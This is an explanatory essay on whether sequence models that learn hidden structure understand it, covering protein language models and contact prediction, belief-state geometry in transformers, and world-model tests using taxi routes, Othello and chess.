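# Whether models that learn hidden structure by predicting sequences understand what they model

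## What a sequence model is trained to do, and what is in dispute

A sequence model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the missing or next items in a sequence, such as words in a sentence, moves in a board game or amino acids in a protein. The program starts with random internal settings, and training adjusts them over a very large number of examples until it gives higher probability to the items that occurred. Nobody writes the rules of the subject into the program. The models behind today's chatbots were first trained this way, on text.

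Some sequence models carry information that is not given explicitly in their training data. The clearest cases are protein language models, which train on proteins written as strings of letters, one letter per amino acid. A protein is a chain that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the strings don't include that shape. *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model's internal numbers can be used to predict which parts of a protein touch after folding. The model, ESM-1b, was trained only to fill in missing letters. The researchers fitted a simple regression to its internal numbers using 20 proteins of known structure, then tested it on 14,842 others. For a protein of L amino acids, they took the L most confident predictions about pairs far apart in the chain, and 41% of these were right. Random guesses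 would score far lower, because a chain of 200 amino acids has 19,900 possible pairs and only a small fraction of them touch. Gremlin, an established tool for predicting these contacts, scored 39%.

A regression fitted on a single protein also scored 39%, though the score varied with the protein chosen and averaged just under 36% over 100 repeats. One protein is far too little data to teach a regression how proteins fold, so the information about touching pairs must already have been in the model, which learned it by training to predict letters. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a model like this understands anything about proteins.

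### Proteins, contacts and coevolution

Cells build proteins mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid, linked in chains of tens to several thousand. The shape into which a chain folds largely determines what the protein does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how Christian Anfinsen made a protein unfold and saw it fold back into the same shape every time. He concluded in 1961 that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. Working out the shape from the sequence is hard, however. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes, so a protein that folds in milliseconds cannot be trying them at random.

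A contact is a pair of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. Rao and colleagues counted a pair as a contact if a chosen carbon atom in one amino acid lay within 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre) of its counterpart in the other. Neighbours in the chain are close whatever the fold, so the most informative contacts are between amino acids far apart in the sequence. These contacts matter because, as Lesk (2020) explains in *Not Enough Natural Data?*, the distances between all pairs of points in an object determine its shape, up to a mirror image. Biologists never have all the distances, but a partial list of close pairs, combined with chemical constraints, can narrow down the shape considerably.

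Protein sequences contain clues about contacts because proteins come in families. The members of a family, usually from many species, descend from a common ancestor. Their sequences have diverged over evolution, but their shapes have stayed similar. Biologists stack these sequences in an alignment, with matching positions in the same column. Each column shows which amino acids have worked at that position.

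Suppose that positions 12 and 80 touch, with a positively charged amino acid at position 12 and a negatively charged one at position 80. Their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other, and organisms with the damaged protein may leave fewer descendants. If position 80 also mutates, from negative to positive, the attraction returns. *Correlated Mutations*, a paper from 2010, calls this kind of repair a compensatory mutation. Across the surviving members of the family, positions 12 and 80 will therefore tend to change together, a tendency called coevolution.

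Coevolution is evidence of contact but doesn't prove it. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, describe the simplest way this inference can fail. If position B touches both A and C, then A and C may change together without touching each other. Two distant positions may also vary together because both help the protein bind to another molecule, or because many sequences in the collection share a recent ancestor. For years these misleading correlations made contact predictions unreliable, and *Correlated Mutations* put their accuracy at barely above 20%.

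Marks and colleagues dealt with indirect correlations by fitting one probability model to the whole alignment. They looked for a set of direct couplings that would jointly explain all the correlations, rather than scoring each pair of positions separately. The link between A and C could then be attributed to B. From the strongest couplings they computed the shapes of 15 proteins, with errors of 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least two thirds of each protein. Gremlin belongs to the same family of methods.

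So protein sequences do contain recoverable information about the fold, which partly explains ESM-1b's results. But users of the older methods had to collect and align the sequences in each protein family, then fit a separate model whose couplings they intended to read as contacts. ESM-1b trained on a mixture of unaligned sequences from across life, and its training task did not involve contacts.

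### Prediction and loss

Training by prediction takes two main forms. In next-item prediction, the model receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next item. Most chatbots start from this task, and *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* applies it to amino acids. In masked prediction, which the ESM models use, the training program hides some items and the model fills them in from what remains on both sides. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* (Vinod, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe. The program picks 15% of the positions at random, replaces 80% of these with a blank symbol and 10% with a random amino acid, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged.

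In both forms, training works to reduce a number called the loss. For a single item the loss is

loss = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that knows nothing and guesses evenly among 20 amino acids gives the right one a probability of 0.05, which costs 4.32 bits. Giving the right one 0.25 costs 2 bits, and giving it 0.5 costs 1 bit. Certainty costs nothing when it is correct. Misplaced confidence is expensive: a model that left only 0.01 for the right answer would pay 6.64 bits, more than it would have paid for guessing evenly.

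In next-item prediction, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss for the sequence is the sum of the losses at each step. If a model gives three successive amino acids probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.05, their joint probability is 0.00625 and the total loss is 2 + 1 + 4.32 = 7.32 bits.

Papers on protein models often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. It can be read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. Guessing evenly over 20 amino acids gives a perplexity of 20, and perfect prediction gives 1. Vinod and colleagues report about 8.8 for ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b, or roughly 3.1 bits per amino acid. The figure depends on the test proteins. *A paired sequence language model for protein-protein interaction modeling*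 reports averages for ESM-2 between 5.70 and 8.40 on three collections of protein pairs. A protein language model is therefore quite uncertain about most individual amino acids, even when its internal numbers reveal a good deal about the fold.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct letter, not on shape, charge or evolution. But a hidden letter often depends on letters elsewhere in the chain, and Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, point out that the model has to identify these dependencies to predict it. In the earlier example of the charged pair, if position 12 is hidden and position 80 is negative, a model that has learned the connection can put most of its probability on the positively charged amino acids. If it splits all its probability evenly between lysine and arginine,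 and one of them is correct, the loss falls to 1 bit. Rao and colleagues found that contact accuracy rose linearly as perplexity fell during training.

After this stage, chatbot makers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### What happens inside the model

ESM-1b is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer is a kind of neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called parameters. ESM-1b has about 650 million parameters. Training changes them, and afterwards they stay fixed.

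The network first replaces each letter with a list of numbers called an embedding. At first, the list reflects little more than which amino acid the letter stands for, so all the lysines in a chain start out much alike. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, the network computes a weight for every pair of positions that sets how much information flows from one to the other, then uses these weights to mix the lists. In the feed-forward step, it processes each position's list separately. After many layers, the list for a lysine reflects its surroundings across the whole chain. A final calculation turns the list at each hidden position into probabilities for the possible letters.

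All the numbers the network computes as it processes an input are its activations. Unlike the parameters, they vary with the input, so researchers search them for information the model has computed about a particular protein. Some of the later activations are also called embeddings. Rives and colleagues, for example, average the lists of activations across all positions to get one embedding for a whole protein.

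The attention weights and a contact map are both square tables with one cell for each pair of positions. ESM-1b produces 660 attention tables for every protein. Rao and colleagues fitted a regression that only had to learn how much weight to give each table, and it used 102 of them. When they used the single best table instead of the regression, accuracy was 29%, close to the 31% that Gremlin reached when restricted to ESM-1b's training sequences.

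### Latent structure

The fold is an example of latent structure, meaning variables or rules that shaped the data but are not written in it. Rives and colleagues similarly write that unobserved variables, such as a protein's structure and stability, leave a record in the sequences evolution has kept.

Othello is a cleaner case because its rules are completely known. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. A model trained on written records of games gets only the squares played, such as f5, d6, c3. The records don't give the colours of the discs, even though those colours determine which moves are legal next.

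In a third example, a sequence model can train on a planet's position at regular intervals and learn to predict the next position. The data doesn't include the gravitational force that bends the planet's path, but a short formula gives that force from the masses and the distance between them, and the same formula holds for every orbit. An Othello board, by contrast, changes with each move, and a fold belongs to a particular protein. Latent structure therefore includes both particular states and general laws, and a model could capture one without the other.

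### Four answers and where they part

If a model trained on sequences does come to carry information about the latent structure behind them, one view is that good prediction requires this. On this view, a model that predicts well enough must contain a model of whatever produced the data, and having one is at least a large part of understanding. Biohub (2026), the research organisation that releases the newest ESM models, expresses this view in describing them as a "world model" of protein biology that has internalised the rules by which proteins fold and function.

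Sceptics answer that a model can predict accurately by using shortcuts, rules that work on familiar data without following the process behind it. Their evidence includes models that fail after a change that should not matter. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested one such change, the consistent renaming of amino acids, in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*.

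A more radical objection is that a model does not understand, however much structure it learns. On this view, patterns among symbols have no meaning by themselves because nothing in them connects the symbols to the things they stand for. Others think it is a mistake to ask for a yes or no answer, because understanding comes in kinds and degrees, and a model can have some of it without having all of it.

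Part of the disagreement is about what the models contain. A regression may recover a protein's contacts from activations that play no role in the model's predictions, so it matters whether the model uses the structure it contains. It also matters whether the model has captured a mechanism or only the regularities that the mechanism left in the data. For proteins, the mechanism is the physics of folding, and the regularities are patterns in the sequences that evolution kept. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* that it is uncertain to what extent these models comprehend the physics.

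The rest of the dispute is about what understanding requires. Some philosophers think it requires grounding, a connection between an internal state and the thing in the world that the state is about. They disagree about whether training on sequences can supply that connection. Others think understanding requires consciousness, in which case even a perfect internal model of protein folding would not be enough.

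## The view that good prediction requires a model of what produces the data

This view begins with the observation that English text is partly predictable, which it would not be if writers chose letters at random. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this predictability by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter. After each guess, the person learned the correct letter and moved on. In one passage, 89 of 129 guesses were right, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. When the person could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

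Encoding English takes about 4.75 bits per letter if the 26 letters and the space are treated as equally likely. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03 bits, and also using the two preceding letters lowers it to 3.1. Shannon estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter from the guesses made with 100 letters in view. He estimated that English is roughly 75% redundant, so an ideal code could store it in about a quarter of the space.

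Shannon also showed why prediction and compression are the same task. If we replace every correctly guessed letter in the passage with a dash, an exact copy of the guesser could restore the text, even though most of the letters are gone. The copy would make the same guesses, fill in each dash with its guess, and read the correct letter wherever there was no dash. Modern compression programs use probabilities instead of single guesses, and can store an item in about as many bits as the predictor's loss on it. A sequence model's total loss on a text is therefore almost exactly the size of the compressed file the model could produce from it.

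Decompressing the file requires the predictor, so a predictor that had memorised the passage could compress it to nothing. Shannon noted that a list of the best guess for every possible run of preceding letters could replace the human guesser. For runs of 100 letters, the list would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, and no amount of text could fill it in. A predictor that does well on new text must therefore rely on regularities that hold across many texts. Shannon described his guessers as knowing the statistics of the language, and did not claim that this amounted to knowledge of the world.

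### From compression to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued that a model's understanding of a text keeps increasing as it gets better at predicting words such as the culprit's name in a detective novel. He was speaking with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the novel has a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the culprit's name is about to follow, and the model has to predict it.

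His general claim was that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network that compresses the correlations in text very well has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same month, he said that a model can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) well only if it understands "the underlying reality" behind it. He could also point to an early experiment in which OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of the network's units tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. A reviewer's opinion affects the words that follow, so tracking it helps with prediction.

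The detective example shows that some words are hard to predict without working out the plot, but it is weaker evidence that training will produce a model that does so. With ten equally likely suspects, an even guess gives a loss of 3.3 bits on the name, so a perfect detective could reduce the loss there by at most that much. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter, the total loss on an 80,000-word novel is about 440,000 bits, and training can first make much larger reductions elsewhere. A defender of Sutskever can reply that tracking who was where and who is lying also helps predict thousands of other words in the book. That seems right, although how much it helps is an empirical question.

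The ESM team applies this view to proteins, with evolution in place of the writer. Evolution tends to keep proteins that work, and whether a protein works depends on physical rules, so a model that learns to predict the surviving sequences should pick up those rules. Biohub calls this the project's core hypothesis. ESMC, the newest model in the series, was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub's evidence includes new proteins designed with the help of these models that bound their targets in the laboratory.

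Both versions leave open how good a prediction has to be before the conclusion follows. For a perfect predictor, there is a mathematical answer.

### The argument from optimal prediction

The argument for this view comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to transformers, using a theorem that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published in 2001.

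If two different pasts give different probabilities for what comes next, a predictor that treats them alike must give the wrong probabilities after at least one of them. Average loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so an optimal predictor must distinguish the two pasts. It doesn't need to distinguish pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future.

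What the predictor needs to keep is a summary of the past for which

P(future | summary) = P(future | whole past).

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The whole past trivially qualifies, so the interesting case is the smallest such summary. Shai and colleagues use the term for the probabilities that an ideal observer gives to each hidden state of the process after seeing the sequence so far. These probabilities determine how likely every possible future is. If the description of the process has no superfluous states, different probabilities over the hidden states also lead to different predictions about some future sequence, so no smaller summary is enough. An optimal predictor must carry this information in some form.

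Two coins are enough to show how it works. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. Someone out of sight tosses one of them, and after each toss switches to the other with probability 0.1. The observer sees only heads and tails, and starts with even odds on the two coins. If the first toss is a head, Bayes' rule gives

probability of A = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Then comes the possible switch. The next toss uses coin A if it was A and stayed, or if it was B and changed:

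0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

So the probability that the next toss is a head is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

The observer then repeats the calculation with 0.82 in place of 0.5. After two tosses the results are as follows.

| Tosses so far | Probability that the next toss uses coin A | Probability of a head |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| head | 0.820 | 0.756 |
| head, head | 0.881 | 0.805 |
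| head, tail | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| tail, head | 0.631 | 0.605 |

The odds depend on the order of the tosses as well as the number of heads, so a head followed by a tail gives different odds from a tail followed by a head. During a long run of heads, the probability of coin A levels off at about 0.889, because there is always a chance that the coin has just changed. The observer can discard the list of tosses and keep only the current probability of coin A, which is called the belief state. Updating it correctly requires knowing the biases of the coins and the rate of switching, and in this sense an optimal predictor needs a model of what produces the data.

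With these coins, the belief state and the odds of a head determine each other, so a model trained to predict the next toss would need the belief state. In other processes, different belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues describe a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0, 1 can tell that the next digit is the random one and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell whether that 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give even odds for the next digit, but the first should be certain that the digit after it is a 0, while the second should give that a probability of 0.25.

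Training on the next item alone would preserve a difference that doesn't affect the next item because the difference will affect a later one. A recurrent network reads items one at a time and keeps only its current internal numbers, so it can't recover a distinction once it has dropped it. The theorem applies directly to networks of this kind. A transformer can look back over the whole sequence at each step, so it could in principle work out the distinction when needed. Shai and colleagues called the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treated it as a hypothesis to test.

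### The first test in transformers

The training data came from hidden Markov models, processes that move at random among hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each move. The two coins form one such model. The main experiment used a process named Mess3, which has three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. An observer's belief about the three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents even odds. Each symbol has a fixed rule for how it moves the point. Plotting the point for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because the same few rules apply repeatedly to their own results.

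The fractal made this prediction unusually specific. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the symbols alone, then recorded its final-layer activations, 64 numbers at each position. They also calculated an ideal observer's belief for each input. A linear regression from the activations to these beliefs reproduced the fractal closely.

A regression with 64 input variables can sometimes produce a desired shape by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The regression still worked on the 80% of inputs held out of the fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern was also absent at the start of training and sharpened as the loss fell.

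In Mess3, as with the coins, the belief state and the odds for the next symbol determine each other, so finding the belief state in a model doesn't show that it represents more than those odds. A second process can test for this. It produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of states in the transformer's activations. The true distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-digit odds accounted for only 31%. So the activations distinguished states that give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for later ones. This information was spread over several layers, and the regression recovered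 it only from all of them together. That fits the theory, because the last layer needs only the odds for the next digit.

These results go beyond the theorem, which guarantees that an optimal predictor carries the belief state but not that a linear regression can read it. Someone had built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without holding the beliefs in linear form. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training produces the linear form. The experiments were small, with three to five hidden states, and they didn't test whether the transformer used the beliefs it contained.

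### What later work confirmed and limited

An ideal observer updates its beliefs one step at a time, calculating each from the last. A transformer's attention step handles all positions at once, so it is not obvious how it could do this. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, analyzed transformers trained on Mess3 and found that attention approximates these updates. It starts from the average probabilities and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, with older symbols counting for less. Applied to two heads in the coin example, this method would start at 0.5, add 0.32 for the latest head and 0.256 for the earlier one, and give 1.076, which is too high to be a probability. The correct value is 0.881. In the trained transformers, the researchers found that the activations after attention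 do form a different fractal from the ideal one, and that the feed-forward step then brings them close to it.

A larger worry is that real text may have too many hidden states behind it for a model to track. Five independent processes with three hidden states each have 243 joint states, and a belief that assigns a probability to each joint state varies in 242 dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the outputs of five such processes, merged into a single stream of symbols that didn't mark which part came from which process. The transformer represented a separate belief about each process. About 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in its activations, close to the theoretical 10 for separate beliefs. This makes it more plausible that a model could track the many hidden variables behind real text.

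Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with the view. They added noise that tied the five beliefs together, so that storing them separately lost some predictive information. The transformers still learned this simpler, approximate form first, within a few hundred training steps, and only slowly expanded beyond it, although they had room for a more accurate one.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the result to two processes that respond to each other's outputs, and tested whether the model used its beliefs. In the model's activations, they replaced the belief about one process with a belief taken from another sequence. This moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those that follow from the new belief, though it did not work for every process they tried.

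Longer training doesn't necessarily bring a model's beliefs to the ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as in the 2024 experiment, and the error in their beliefs kept shrinking along with the loss. He then trained one for 100 million steps. Its error fell, then rose and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't calculate the ideal beliefs exactly, and this one may have been converging on a close approximation that it could calculate.

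All of these models were small and trained on the process they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each one strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to appear in its training data. The language models had to infer the process from the string. Regressions recovered the ideal beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and replacing the beliefs in the activations shifted the predictions accordingly. This is the best evidence so far that the effect isn't limited to toy models.

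Balcells and colleagues set out the limits of this evidence. They chose processes that the models already predicted well. Editing the belief also changes the next-letter odds it contains, so it is unclear whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. The predictions were also less impressive than the activations. One of the stronger models typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

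Results on natural language are weaker still. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but sometimes moved to a neighbour. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A regression on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text. The regression predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was still 0.41 on the same documents for a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped anywhere on the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the traces each direction left in the text, and only a small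 part from learning how the hidden state moves.

Nobody knows the true hidden states behind human-written text, so a model trained on it can't be compared with an ideal observer. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as a set of beliefs would. He found 13 candidates. In five, the position within the shape predicted upcoming words better than any single feature could, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one candidate also had supporting evidence from pushing the activations towards a corner, and its corners seemed to correspond to grammatical person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

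### Where the argument stops

The theorem is about optimal prediction, and a near-optimal predictor can work very differently. With the two coins, an observer who ignores the past has an average loss of 1 bit per toss. Tracking the belief state over the whole history lowers the loss to about 0.77 bits. A simpler rule, which only expects the next toss to match the last one with probability 0.756, has a loss of 0.80 bits. It achieves most of the reduction without keeping a running estimate of which coin is in use. A low loss by itself is therefore poor evidence of a belief state, and researchers have to look inside the model.

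The theorem also does not cover what a model does with sequences unlike those it trained on. A finite training set leaves out many such sequences, and a model can match its training data while going wrong elsewhere, as some models of planetary orbits do. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), which comes from the same research tradition, notes that analysing the ideal predictor does not predict how a trained model will generalise. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever came to describe the generalisation of large language models as "inadequate". This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of his earlier remarks, that accurate prediction already brings understanding of the underlying reality, though he had always said that this understanding grows by degrees.

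Even a perfect predictor might not learn the mechanism that produces the data. The two coins could be replaced with a single coin over a hidden magnet. One polarity makes the coin land heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the polarity reverses with probability 0.1 after each toss. The sequences and belief states would have exactly the same probabilities as before, so training on heads and tails could not distinguish the two set-ups, however long it lasted. The predictor can learn that there are two conditions, how each affects the toss and how often they change. Whether that counts as a model of the process depends on what one wants from it, since it is enough for forecasting but not for predicting what would happen if someone removed the magnet.

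The same data can also come from processes with different numbers of hidden states. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given set of sequences, and that predicting the data can require more states than producing it. Similarly, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint sequence of two outputs can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding two neatly separated beliefs in a model therefore does not prove that two agents produced the data.

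This matters for the ESM hypothesis because the process that put protein sequences into databases includes common ancestry and biologists' choices about which organisms to sequence, as well as physics. An optimal predictor of those databases would have to track all three. It would need to capture the physics only as far as it affects which amino acids are likely, and could do so in any form that helped predict them.

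## The view that accurate prediction can rest on shortcuts

Sceptics distinguish what a system outputs from how it produces that output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in which a machine's makers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies make sense whatever the person types, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and therefore that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

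Block thought a system could be intelligent without working like a human. Suppose we met Martians who talked, wrote and traded with us as equals, and psychologists then found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. If that is right, careful enough tests of behaviour might reveal that it lacks intelligence.

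Nobody could build Block's machine, because if a person can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the list needs at least 10⁶⁰ conversations. A trained network can't store a list like that, or Shannon's list of best guesses. But many procedures lie between a complete table and a faithful model of the process, including rules of thumb that work on most of the data. Sceptics need only show that models use some of these. Unlike Block's machine, which never gives a wrong answer, a shortcut fails on some inputs, so researchers can look for the failures.

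Two rules can predict all the available data perfectly and still disagree about what comes next. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could come from doubling, which makes the next number 32. It could also come from placing points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line, and counting the largest number of regions into which the lines can divide the circle. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, and five give 16, but six give 31.

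### Legal moves without a record of the board

Researchers who train models on games often check what share of the predicted moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that this share can be very high for a model that keeps no record of the game. In their example, a version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If the grid has 1,000 rows, columns fill up only towards the end, so a model that picks a column at random predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

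They also prove that a model whose next-move predictions are right in every position has captured all the states and rules. As the example shows, a model that is right in 99% of positions may be far from capturing them all, because two different boards can permit the same moves for a long time. In one pair they analyse, it takes at least four moves to reveal any difference, and some sequences reveal none until the 30th move.

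Their tests therefore check whole continuations instead of single moves. The tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A theorem John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s guarantees that, in the simplest description of such a world, any two states have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other.

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. On a regular street grid, going east then north leads to the same corner as going north then east, so a model should allow the same onward routes after both. The researchers count a route as allowed if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%. Compression precision measures how often the model allows the same onward routes after both sequences in such a pair.

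The distinction test scores a model on two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are valid after one sequence but not the other, and distinction recall is the share of these that the model also allows after only that sequence. Distinction precision is the share of the continuations the model allows after only one sequence that are in fact valid after only that sequence. The random Connect-4 player has a recall of 0 because it allows every move in every position.

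### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used New York taxi records, which give the pick-up and drop-off points of each ride. The researchers combined them with a map of Manhattan containing 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One training set contained the shortest routes, another the routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third random walks through the streets. The researchers trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction.

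All three models did extremely well by the usual measures. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and 96% to 99% of complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection from each model's activations in more than 90% of cases. The models did worse on the new tests.

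| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The last two columns come from a test in which the researchers sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, called a detour here, that always left a valid way to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest routes were valid. With detours at 10% of turns, it rarely reached the destination, and at 50% it never did. The model trained on random walks still succeeded 97% of the time with detours at 50% of turns.

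The low compression scores may exaggerate how inconsistent the model is. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair, and a single disagreement on any turn meant failure. If each continuation had 40 turns and the model were inconsistent on only 0.2% of them, it would pass about 9% of the time. Training on shortest routes also partly explains the low distinction recall, because it rewards a model for giving a legal turn in the wrong direction less than 1% probability. The detour test avoids both problems because it counts any valid route to the destination. It puts the model in situations that were rare in training, but a map would be most useful in those situations.

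The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections in place and used real streets wherever possible, adding a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Its routes had an error rate of about 20%, because the starting points and destinations were chosen differently from those in training. For comparison, the researchers introduced random errors into the same share of correct routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just isolated slips.

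Even so, the random-walk model handled most detours and told different places apart almost perfectly. It was larger than the model trained on shortest routes and saw about 40 times as much data. But the simulated-traffic model, which was as large as the random-walk model and saw 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, did no better than the shortest-route model. So the variety of the routes probably mattered a lot. Similarly, an Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed the tests almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed. Training a model to predict the next item can therefore lead to a consistent record of the state, but it doesn't guarantee one.

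Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to a language model, GPT-4, using puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its judgements about which further clues were possible matched only 21% of the time. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, so the result is useful mainly as an example of how a model can give correct answers but make inconsistent judgements.

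In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to remedy the taxi models' failures by training models to predict up to eight turns at once. This pushes histories with the same future towards the same activations, which is what the compression test measures, but it can also create false connections. In a toy network with the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that appeared in neither route. To prevent this, they added a term to the loss that pulled each forecast towards the activations the model would have had after seeing the turns in between. Compression precision on the shortest-route data rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69.2% to 73.3%, but most of the problem remained.

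### Looking for failures on purpose

A model with high average accuracy on test games can still fail in ways that an opponent could find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on records of chess games, varying the data and the training method. The models trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. The researchers then had each model play Black against a program designed to cause mistakes. At every turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

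The most robust models had trained on 16 million human games. The program forced one of these models into an illegal move in about 39% of games that started from familiar openings and 86% of games that started with 60 random legal moves. Against an opponent that played at random, the model made an illegal move in 11% of games from familiar openings and 50% from the random ones. The model had learned a great deal about legal chess, but its reliability depended on how closely the position resembled those in its training data, even though the rules are the same in every position.

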